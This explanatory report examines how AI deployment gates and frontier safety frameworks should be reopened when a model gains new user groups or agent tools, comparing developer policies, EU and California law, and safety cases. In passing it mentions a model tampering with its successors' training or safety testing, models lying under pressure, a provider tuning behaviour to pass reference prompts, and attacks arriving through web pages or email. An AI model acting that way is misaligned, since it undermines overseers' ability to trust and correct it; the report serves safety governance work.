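# Recalibrating deployment gates when an AI system gains new users or new agent powers

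## What a deployment gate checks and what it takes for granted

A deployment gate is a decision point at which an AI system must meet stated conditions before its developer releases it or widens access to it. Large AI developers build such gates into their published safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and finds that nine include conditions for halting a planned deployment. Engineering teams use the same idea on a smaller scale, as an automatic check that a new version of a chatbot must pass before it reaches customers.

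In both settings, someone writes the conditions with particular people and uses in mind. The developer may later give other people access or give the system new agent powers, which are abilities beyond producing text: using tools, accounts and memory, or working for long periods without a person. The conditions can then stop protecting anyone, even though the model hasn't changed. Recalibration means changing a gate's measures, thresholds, tests or required safeguards to fit the new conditions of use.

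A deployment gate uses evaluation results to decide whether a system reaches its users, and a bad result blocks it. An evaluation measures something about the system, such as how often it answers a dangerous question. Safeguards, such as refusal training, a classifier that screens messages, monitoring, permission limits and identity checks, lower risk while people use the system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable certificates, separates the evidence, which establishes what people know about a deployment, from the mechanism that converts that knowledge into permission or prohibition for one jurisdiction and one domain.

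A deployment gate can work as designed even when the measurement it relies on is little better than guessing. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether 1,200 answers stuck to their source documents. The cheaper judge always followed the required output format, yet it scored only 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A stronger judge scored 0.783, with results ranging from 0.62 to 0.88 depending on the subject area.

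### The parts of a gate condition

A gate condition is one requirement at a gate. It includes a measure, a threshold, and the test that produces the measurement, plus other parts when written out in full.

Take an invented assistant. It answers questions in text, it has no tools, and the company behind it admits adults only. The company now wants to open it to teenagers, and to give it a browser and an email account so that it can look things up, fill in forms and send messages on a user's behalf. The model will stay the same. One condition at its present gate might look like this (every entry is invented):

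| Part | What it settles | Entry for the invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What the condition should prevent | A reply that encourages a user in crisis to hurt themselves |
| Measure | What the testers count | The share of test conversations with such a reply |
| Threshold | Where passing ends | An upper limit on that share, which the company fixes before the test |
| Test cases | The situations the testers try | Conversations in the voice of distressed adults |
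| Tools and run length | What the system can reach in the test, and how long it works alone | No tools; a person answers after every reply |
| Safeguards assumed on | What protects users during the test | Refusal training and a classifier on replies |
| Users assumed | Who will be on the other side | Adults who accepted the terms of service |
| Approver | Who signs | The head of safety |
| Expiry date | When the approval lapses | After a year, or with a new model |

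If the company makes both changes, the measure and the threshold still make sense, and rerunning the test would give about the same share as before. But the entries for tools and users are now false, and the expiry clause doesn't apply because the model hasn't changed.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers catastrophes that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Testers measure capability with the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of efficacy and a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is small enough for the proposed deployment. OpenAI's leadership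 makes the final decision.

Some of the claims that OpenAI lists as possible grounds for approval depend directly on who uses the system and what it can reach. One, "trust-based access", is that the people who get the model will not use it for severe harm. Another, which OpenAI files under system architecture, is that the model cannot do the harm because it lacks the output channels or the permissions. Both can be good arguments, but opening the model to the general public undoes the first, and giving it an email account can undo the second, whatever its test scores.

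An assessment can expire after a particular event or after a set time. Zeloni and colleagues tie their validation of a judge to the exact model version, instructions and threshold, so switching judges invalidates it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondhand summary, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider the reports on its most capable models at least every six months and to revise them when new integrations increase risk.

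### Capability thresholds, failure rates and operational requirements

Gate conditions come in three broad kinds, and a change of users or powers affects each differently.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says Astra can discover previously unknown security flaws and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance, provided that it has "the right tools and access". Whether a model meets this threshold therefore depends partly on its tools and access. A threshold can also depend on the users, as the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons does, because it is based on what a model adds for a "novice",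 which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

A developer can set a threshold before specifying the safeguards it calls for. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet set a safeguard standard for Critical, but it committed the company to halt further development until it had specified one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came near the threshold.

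OpenAI runs capability tests with refusals almost entirely disabled, so a new group of users should hardly affect the scores, though new tools may well do so. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, citing steady progress in scaffolds. The larger gap is in the kind of harm covered, since a threshold set at thousands of deaths does not protect one unhappy fifteen-year-old whom a chatbot handles badly.

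A behavioural failure rate is the share of test cases in which the system does something it should not. Two conditions of this kind appeared in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025): the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark of whether a model lies under pressure. A critical blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes both and calls the thresholds "near-meaningless". It is hard to disagree about a limit that tolerates lying in almost half the cases. (The figures date from August 2025, and xAI has since published a newer framework.)

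The post also quotes xAI's reasoning about Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant, so it did not consider the model's MASK results a serious concern. The written condition made no exception based on expected use. The reasoning may be sound, but it holds only as long as people use the model for code.

An operational requirement concerns what the developer maintains around the system, such as monitoring, and a reviewer checks that it exists and works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists close monitoring of model behaviour among the company's measures for internal deployment. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A gate may also require documentation, sometimes well before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI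 argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

The kinds can also combine. OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds that all developers would share, with proof of adequate safeguards at each, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The criteria for the first threshold would centre on whether people can monitor what the models do, since OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

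### Deploy, block or ask a person

Somebody, or some program, then has to turn the results into a decision. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a technical report on testing AI agents, defines a deployment gate as a function that takes the verdicts $V$ on a set of test scenarios and a measure of coverage $C$, and returns one of three answers:

$$
G(V, C) = \begin{cases} \text{deploy} & \text{if the suite passes and } C \ge C_{\min} \\ \text{block} & \text{if the suite fails} \\ \text{manual} & \text{if the suite is inconclusive or } C < C_{\min} \end{cases}
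$$

Coverage is how much of the agent the tests exercised, and $C_{\min}$ is the lowest coverage the team will accept. The suite fails if any scenario fails.

The third answer exists because agents behave differently from run to run, so a test yields a range instead of a fixed score. In Bhardwaj's example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. It succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, or 90%, but the result is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. At the same 90% success rate, the result is still inconclusive after 100 runs, and the lower end of the interval rises just above 85% only after 200. A gate with two answers would have to pass or fail the agent after 50 runs, either releasing it on thin evidence or blocking it when it may be fine. Bhardwaj sends the inconclusive result to a person, because a team may accept such a result under human oversight.

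Other designs also allow an outcome between approval and rejection. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) assigns a "hold" to versions that narrowly miss a threshold. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a pass rate of 95% or more brings automatic approval, a rate below 80% brings rejection, and anything in between needs an authorised human operator. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards before it recommends a release. Zeloni and colleagues add a fourth state, "not evaluable", and a rule that missing evidence can never produce a pass.

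An overall pass rate of 95% doesn't show what happened in the other 5% of cases. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) therefore adds hard blocks, so a critical safety failure or a tool-use violation stops the release however high the pass rate is.

Deployment gates are not very reliable yet. In simulations by Zeloni and colleagues, their own gate promoted 22% to 35% of the versions that had become worse, while a naive gate promoted 29% to 42%.

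Bhardwaj's gate can miss a change of users because its coverage score, $C$, doesn't account for who the users are. $C$ is the geometric mean of coverage in five dimensions: the tools the tests used, the decision paths, the internal states, the extreme values of tool settings, and the underlying models. New tools do lower $C$, because tool coverage is the share of available tools that the tests have used, and the old tests use none of the new ones. But the drop can be small. Suppose an agent has ten tools, all of them tested, and gains two more (invented figures). Tool coverage falls to 10/12, or 83%, but if the other four dimensions stand at 100%, overall coverage is still 96%.

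None of the gate's dimensions describes the users. In Bhardwaj's algorithm for running the gate, each verdict compares the candidate with an earlier baseline, which shows whether the agent has got worse. If a company opened an otherwise unchanged agent to teenagers, there would be nothing new to compare, so a gate that returned "deploy" last time should do so again.

### How risk can rise while the failure rate stays the same

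A test of a safeguard typically measures how often the system fails once a risky situation has come up. How many failures then occur in the world depends on how many such situations there are. In words, expected failures = users × uses per user × prevalence × failure rate after safeguards. In symbols:

$$E = N \times u \times q \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of users and $u$ is the average number of conversations or tasks per user over some period. Prevalence, $q$, is the share of those conversations or tasks in which the risky situation arises, and $f$ is the share of those situations in which the system fails with its safeguards on. The product is exact if $q$ is a share of conversations or tasks, but it can be wrong if $q$ is a share of people, because those who meet the risky situation may also be the heaviest users.

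Failures differ in gravity, so each kind of failure $k$ needs its own $E_k$ and a weight $s_k$ for severity:

$$R = \sum_k s_k E_k$$

$R$ is one way to quantify residual risk, and a developer who adopts a risk budget sets a ceiling on the $E_k$. Because $E$ is an average, it doesn't show whether failures are clustered in time. For example, a trick that anyone can copy may cause no failures for months and then thousands in a day.

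A test suite of risky situations gives an estimate of $f$ but no information about the other factors. Similarly, Zeloni and colleagues note that an average over their own test sets reflects the design of the test, because the sets often deliberately include extra critical cases. They therefore let teams reweight the results by actual traffic.

Suppose a new group gains access, and the risky situation comes up five times as often among them as among existing users (an invented figure). If the system handles the situation as well as before, $f$ is unchanged, but with equal use each newcomer accounts for five times as many failures as an existing user. Severity may also rise if the same bad reply does more harm to a fifteen-year-old than to an adult.

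A new agent power changes different factors. If people can hand over whole errands, they may use the system more, which raises $u$. The sum also gains new kinds of failure, because a browser exposes the system to text that strangers wrote and an email account lets it send messages that nobody can take back. For these failures, $f$ is unknown because the old suite doesn't test for them, and readers of a test report can easily mistake a missing value for zero.

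Prevalence is often the hardest factor to estimate before launch. xAI says in its 2025 framework, and again in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), that it is difficult to anticipate everything the general public might do with a model. The 2025 framework adds that most use is private, which limits what outside reports can reveal. The company behind the invented assistant has records of adults typing questions, but none of teenagers doing so or of anyone using the assistant with a browser and an email account.

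## Which changes should reopen a gate

The hypothetical assistant's approval expires only after a year or when the model is replaced, so adding teenage users, a browser and an email account would not reopen its gate. The company needs better triggers, meaning stated events or measured changes that require it to review the gate. Large developers and lawmakers in the EU and California have published triggers. Most apply when the model changes. Several also cover new tools, but few cover new users unless those users raise the risk of a catastrophe.

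### What developers count as a change

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold and whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes how a deployment could lead to severe harm and how well the safeguards work, while a separate Capabilities Report holds the test results. Covered deployments include "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable", such as fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights or adding "significant new features".

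A browser and an email account would probably count as significant new features. A new group of users isn't among the examples, but "deployment conditions" is vague enough to include one. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. None of this applies to a model with no plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

The rewritten framework that Constantin reported on in August 2026 doesn't seem to have come out by mid-November. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in September, it applied the existing framework and linked to the 2025 announcement.

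OpenAI has described a trigger that does depend on users. Its November account of how it manages risk divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, practical use by employees, and release to outside people and organisations. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and at each stage OpenAI considers whether the protections suffice for the model's "capabilities and access". So the same model is reviewed when its users change from researchers to employees, and again when they change from employees to the public. But a chatbot open to adults is already in the last stage, so admitting teenagers doesn't move it to a new one.

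Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a narrower rule for repeating tests. Google assesses a new frontier model against its capability thresholds before the first external release. It assesses a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. To check for such changes, Google compares newly trained versions with the last one it assessed on factors such as size, modality (for example, whether the model handles images or sound) and general benchmark scores. It may then run lighter automated tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds.

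The two-part test spares Google a full assessment every time a model gets better at something harmless. But because both conditions must hold, a change that doesn't affect the model's capabilities can never meet the test. Suppose Google had accepted a model's risks partly because only vetted laboratories could use it. Opening the model to everyone would remove that reason, but the test still wouldn't require a new assessment.

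Google does consider the audience once a model has reached a threshold. Its internal governance must then find the residual risk acceptable before an external deployment. One factor is the deployment's scope, because a small private release may carry much less risk than a large public one. Below the thresholds, Google deems the risk acceptable regardless of who the users are.

The framework also has an exemption that depends heavily on who the users are. Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers", if its governance function accepts the residual risk. It may do so even if the model has reached a threshold, but if that threshold is critical, the decision needs a safety case, a structured argument that the use is safe enough. The exemption makes sense because early testers help developers find problems. But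 it covers them only while the group stays small and trusted, and the clause includes no maximum number of testers and no criteria for trusting them.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, explicitly includes new tools among the changes that can require a new report on a model. Meta publishes a "preparedness report" on the risks, test results and safeguards of each frontier release. An existing model needs a new report if significant changes "materially increase capabilities" in the areas Meta tracks, and Meta's examples include code execution tools, agent scaffolding and new inputs such as vision. Meta also promises to update a report promptly after "a change in circumstances that materially alters our previous risk assessment", such as a major incident or a deployment with more affordances, including a move from a closed deployment to an open release. An open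 release changes who can use the model as well as what they can do with it, so this example comes close to treating new users as a reason for an update.

Meta has a separate rule for what it calls controlled deployments, in which a limited percentage of a product's users get a model before everyone else. The rule requires a preliminary assessment before such a deployment if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable than its predecessors in catastrophic risk areas. If Meta then raised the share of users from, say, 1% to 20% without changing the model, the rule wouldn't require another assessment.

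Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports on the safety of its models as they stand at publication. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several models together and lists changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also allow a developer to write one analysis for a broad category of models, so a new release does not necessarily need a new analysis.

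Anthropic's thresholds are unusual because they concern "capability or usage". One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The first two conditions can be met without any change to the model, so a customer that gives an existing model access to its most important systems could bring the model over the threshold. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a system might tamper with the training or safety testing of its successors, and later perhaps in governments.

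OpenAI also has a requirement that depends on how widely its own staff use a model. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that has reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model acting on harmful aims of its own. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, adds a "probably" to its description of this requirement, so even close readers may find it hard to tell when it applies.

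### What the law counts as a change

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader trigger than Google's two-part test. Providers of the most capable models can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI does so. OpenAI updates its Model Report, which documents the risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework's three examples are further training that materially changes capabilities, a serious incident, and a case in which "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk".

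Under this wording a change of use is enough, even if the model is no more capable than before. A new browser could count as an integration, and a new audience as a change of use. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks "may no longer hold". This is perhaps the most useful idea in these documents, because a developer that writes down its assumptions can later check whether they are still true.

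At its six-monthly check on its most capable models, OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The check therefore wouldn't prompt an update for an unchanged model with entirely new users. The general duty to update still applies, but someone has to notice that the new users have made a difference.

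The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification", which matters mainly for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that grade students or screen job applicants. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies, so a company that specified adult users and then sold the same system to schools might have changed the purpose without changing the model.

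For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines use an indicative amount of computing power to judge whether a modification is substantial. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) object that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and misses many changes to the system around a model. Adding a browser or admitting teenagers, for example, takes little or no training, so the threshold would miss both.

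California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. It leaves much of the decision about which modifications are substantial to the developers, because large ones must explain in their own frameworks how they decide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as its framework under the California law, but it applies the update rule described above only to models subject to the EU Act. For other models, OpenAI says it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk profile has materially changed.

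### An unchanged model with new users

The table shows which changes each rule's wording covers. "Possibly" means the rule could be read to cover the change but doesn't mention it, so whether it applies depends on who interprets it.

| Rule | New model | New tool, same model | New user group, same model | Many more users, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes, if it is a significant feature | Possibly | Possibly; explicit only for large-scale internal use |
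| Google, two-part test | Yes | Possibly, if it adds meaningful capability | No | No |
| Google, residual risk above a threshold | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, through the scope of deployment | Yes, through the scope of deployment |
| Meta, preparedness reports | Yes | Yes, if it materially raises capability | Possibly; explicit only for open release | Possibly |
| Anthropic, capability or usage thresholds | Yes, if it is capable enough | Yes, if it opens up sensitive assets | Yes, if they use it in high-stakes settings | Possibly, if reliance grows |
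| EU Code, as OpenAI applies it | Yes | Yes, if it materially raises risk | Possibly, as a change of use | Possibly, as a change of use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if unforeseen and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test | Yes, if unforeseen and it changes the intended purpose | Unlikely |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Suppose each developer in turn owned the invented assistant and opened it to teenagers with no other change. Probably none of the rules would require a review. OpenAI and Google would look for a dangerous capability, and the model has gained none. Meta's framework has a clause about changed circumstances, but the framework covers catastrophic outcomes in chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Anthropic's usage threshold wouldn't apply because the teenagers don't give the assistant access to sensitive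 assets. California wouldn't require a report because the model hasn't been modified.

The EU Code comes closest because a change of use can be enough. But it covers severe risks, and OpenAI's definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Mishandled conversations with distressed teenagers fall well below that. The AI Act's rules on substantial modification would matter if the company sold the assistant to schools for grading, but probably not if it only lowered the minimum age.

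OpenAI and Google both note that they handle less severe risks through other safety work, so a developer may well review a launch for teenagers under another policy. But anyone who treats a frontier framework as a complete list of reasons to reopen a gate could overlook such a launch.

The result is different for a dangerous model. Suppose a developer has a model that passed the High threshold for biological weapons, offers it only to vetted laboratories, and now wants to open it to everyone. If OpenAI's Safeguards Report relied on "trust-based access", it would no longer apply, and the Preparedness Framework would require a new one. Google would have to weigh a much larger scope of deployment. Meta's threat scenarios distinguish high-skill from low-skill actors, so a change in who has access could materially alter its risk assessment. Under the EU Code, the new use would plausibly increase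 a systemic risk. SB 53 still wouldn't obviously require a new report, because the model is the same.

Growth is harder to use as a trigger than a new audience because it has no launch date. Expected failures rise with the number of users, but none of the clauses compared here includes a user count, so a service could grow from one million users to a hundred million without crossing a stated threshold.

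### Changes that outsiders cannot see

A trigger also depends on somebody knowing a change has happened. Abraham and Bucknall studied "silent updates", changes to a deployed system that materially affect its behaviour without public disclosure. The model's weights may stay the same while the provider rewrites the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's message), adjusts a safety classifier or sends requests to a different model.

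One study scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model. Its 29 questions covered topics such as version names, change logs and whether a safety evaluation identifies the version that customers get. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8, although parts of Meta's service were hard to check because they were open only to a limited group during the study. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a low score doesn't mean a model is unsafe.

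None of the nine companies gives an outsider a way to confirm that the system answering a request is the one in the published evaluation, though seven publish numerical safety results and six compare successive versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, refers to the models as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request a dated version such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over nineteen months.

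The same gap affects chatbots. None of the seven companies that run both an API and a consumer chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is using at any given time. Someone checking whether the invented assistant's old test still applied would have to rely on what the company told them.

Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosts, which are services that run models from several developers. Six met three of the four transparency criteria for hosts, and Fireworks AI met two. A model with the same name can have different safeguards on different services. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't. A customer who moves from Azure to OpenAI's API may lose a safeguard that the original gate depended on.

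Better tracking is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each model version by a content hash, a code computed from its files, so an evaluator can later check that the model is identical to the one tested. Terms of service can be a harder obstacle, since six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on using the service to build competing products. Abraham and Bucknall report that disclosure after release was also one of the weakest areas in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, another public rating.

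They propose to replace the vague idea of a "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | A large enough shift in behaviour across a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
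| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, tool access, routing, computing budget or similar parts | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

Giving the invented assistant a browser and an email account would immediately set off the component trigger, because it changes the assistant's tool access. If the tools also gave it a dangerous new capability, the company would have to fully re-evaluate it. This is clearly better than asking whether the new features are "significant".

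Opening the assistant to teenagers would set off none of the three triggers. The model would score the same on the benchmarks and respond to the fixed prompts as before, and the company would not have replaced any component. If the company rewrote the system prompt for younger users, it would have to disclose the new prompt but not the new audience. The proposal therefore fails to cover a change of users, as do the rules it would improve on.

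The study has other limits. One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author later audited the evidence but didn't score the companies independently. The scoring deliberately used only public information and ordinary API access, because regulators and customers often have nothing more. Some counts are also uncertain. For example, Abraham and Bucknall say in one place that three companies document behaviour changes for each version, and in another that four do. None of this threatens the main finding that no company lets outsiders match the evaluation to the product, because a single counterexample would refute it, and they looked for one and found none.

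The proposed triggers are less settled. Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative, and someone still has to choose which behaviours matter. A provider could also tune its system to behave well on the reference prompts while its behaviour changed on others. Rotating the prompts or giving independent testers a secret set would make this harder, though the researchers don't expect it to solve the problem.

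### Who decides what is material

Almost every clause above depends on a word such as "material", "significant" or "substantial". Abraham and Bucknall criticise the frameworks and laws for rarely tying these words to a measurable change in behaviour. In company frameworks, the developer decides whether these words apply. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether an unclear case is covered. Google's two-part test depends on what Google believes. Meta publishes its reports "as appropriate" and leaves the decision on deployment to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk.

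A developer that calls a change material may have to delay its own product, so it has a reason not to. Even a team acting in good faith will tend to see a feature it has worked on for months as a modest extension of what the company has already approved.

The developers have reasons for wanting discretion. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore recommends asking developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe and letting them choose how to make it. OpenAI now releases models more often and wants automated evaluations that can keep pace, with deeper investigations where necessary. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young, and it wants safeguards to be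 proportionate to the risk.

A numerical rule written for chatbots could miss an agent that causes harm through its tools, and it could also force weeks of testing after a harmless edit to a system prompt. If every small change led to a full evaluation, staff would soon look for ways to avoid calling anything a change.

But flexibility also makes a promise hard to check. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, includes a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. He objects that the company's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, and he disputed parts of Calvin's list.

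Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must provide a risk analysis and whether the analysis is adequate. That would address the conflict of interest, but version 3.0 of the company's own policy went only part of the way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy required an independent reviewer if a model was "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic deemed the report "significantly redacted", so the developer's judgement still affected whether an outsider had to check its work.

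A developer can resolve part of the dispute by separating the decision to open a review from the decision about how much to test. The decision to open a review can be nearly mechanical. In the invented company's gate condition, the entries for tools, run length, safeguards and users record the assumptions behind the approval. A launch plan that makes any of them false should reopen the gate, whether or not the product team thinks the difference matters. The reviewers can then decide how to respond, perhaps with a short note for a small change or a new set of tests if the agent gains a browser.

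This would reopen the gate if teenagers joined but not if the number of users grew, since the condition limits users to adults but doesn't limit how many there are. The company could also record the number of monthly users at approval and reopen the gate when that number doubles. Doubling is an invented and arbitrary threshold, but by then the company should expect about twice as many failures.

Someone will still have to decide which changes need no further testing. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits on sensitive information. If a developer documented its reasoning in the same way for every change it judged immaterial, a later reviewer could compare that reasoning with what happened after launch.

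## Deciding which earlier evidence still counts

When a change reopens a gate, reviewers should work out which earlier test results it affects before anyone runs a new test. Discarding all the results would waste work, because many will still hold, but if reviewers keep them all, they may admit teenagers based on conversations written for adults. Google makes a similar check for a whole model when it considers whether a new version undermines the justification for accepting its risks. The check is more useful when reviewers apply it to each test.

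### Reuse, rerun or build a new test

For each piece of evidence, the reviewers write down what must be true for the result to support approval. The gate condition already records some of these assumptions. The reviewers mark the assumptions that the change would make false, and then choose what to do with the evidence:

- Reuse the result if the change breaks no assumption, or only one that couldn't plausibly affect the result.
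- Rerun the test if it still measures the right thing but the new conditions could change the result.
- Build a new test if the old one would measure the wrong thing however often the company repeated it.

It can be hard to tell whether rerunning a test is enough, but a good check is whether the test would include the new conditions. If the invented company switches on the browser and repeats its dangerous-knowledge questions, the browser can change the answers. But if it admits teenagers and repeats its self-harm test, the test conversations will still be in adult voices, so the score will be about the same and the company will learn nothing new.

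The table sorts seven pieces of evidence for the invented assistant (every entry is invented). It treats the two changes separately.

| Evidence | What it assumes | Admitting teenagers | Adding a browser and email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test: requests the assistant should turn down | The same rules apply to every user, and the assistant can only write text | Reuse for requests it must refuse from anyone; build new for requests it may grant only to adults | Rerun with the tools on |
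| Self-harm test, written by adults | Users in crisis talk like the adults who wrote the test | Build new, with people who know how teenagers talk | Rerun with the tools on, since search results can now enter a reply |
| Jailbreak test: skilled testers try to get round the safeguards | Attackers are users, and they are less skilled than the testers | Reuse | Build new, since an attack can now arrive in a web page or an email |
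| Privacy test: whether replies reveal personal details | Personal details come only from training data or the current chat | Rerun with the kinds of details teenagers share | Build new, since the assistant can now send details to other people |
| Dangerous-knowledge test, with refusals off | The model works without tools | Reuse | Rerun with the browser on |
| Monitoring test: staff plant bad conversations and count how many the monitor catches | Harm shows up in text, and staff have time to read it | Rerun with conversations from the new self-harm test | Build new, since the monitor must now catch actions |
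| Ban test: how long a banned user takes to get back in | Everyone signs up through the same identity check | Rerun, since teenagers will use a different check | Reuse |

Some of these entries are debatable. The company can reuse its earlier jailbreak test when it adds teenage users because the testers were more skilled than almost any teenager, but a teenager may have far more time than a paid tester. If the test lasted only a day, the reviewers might prefer to rerun it for longer.

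### How a safety case shows what has broken

This sorting is much easier if the developer has already written a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties that argument to "a given operational context", which for the most capable AI models includes who can access the model and how. New users or new powers therefore change what the argument is about, even if every test result in it is still correct. Aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry have long used safety cases, and Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argues that AI developers should draw more on those fields' methods.

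Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to build such an argument for cyberattacks. They break a general claim into narrower ones until a test can support each. At some point they have to replace a claim about the world with one about a test. For example, a developer may argue that a model is bad at finding security flaws because it fails a set of flaw-finding exercises. This works only if the exercises and test conditions represent the real world, so Goemans and colleagues attach that assumption to the argument as a "side-claim". They also record "defeaters", reasons why the evidence might not support the claim.

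The invented company's safety case might claim that the assistant rarely encourages a user in crisis to hurt themselves. The evidence is the failure rate in the self-harm test, and the side-claim is that the test conversations resemble real ones. A bare test report might give only the failure rate. With the safety case, a reviewer who learns about the teenagers can find the side-claim, see that it is now false, and trace every conclusion that depended on it.

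Reviewers can only check assumptions that somebody wrote down. Goemans and colleagues also give no evidence for some side-claims, such as the claim that they have identified all the main ways a test could understate a model's ability.

### Arguments from inability and arguments from safeguards

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model could help cause the harm and relies on safeguards to prevent it. Different changes invalidate each kind of argument.

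New agent powers are the main threat to an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues note that a web browser, or software that lets a model work as an agent, can "dramatically improve" its performance. Where the threat comes from sophisticated attackers, they want developers to test with the best tools and techniques available. A developer that did so could probably keep its argument after adding an ordinary browser, but the invented company can't, because it tested without tools. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes durability an explicit premise of inability arguments, meaning that the model must remain incapable even as it learns or people modify it during deployment.

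New users usually weaken an inability argument less, because a model that can't do something can't do it for anyone. But some of these arguments are about how much a model adds to a particular person's skill. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a model that can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the developer opened the model to professional hackers, that claim would still be true, but it would no longer address the main risk.

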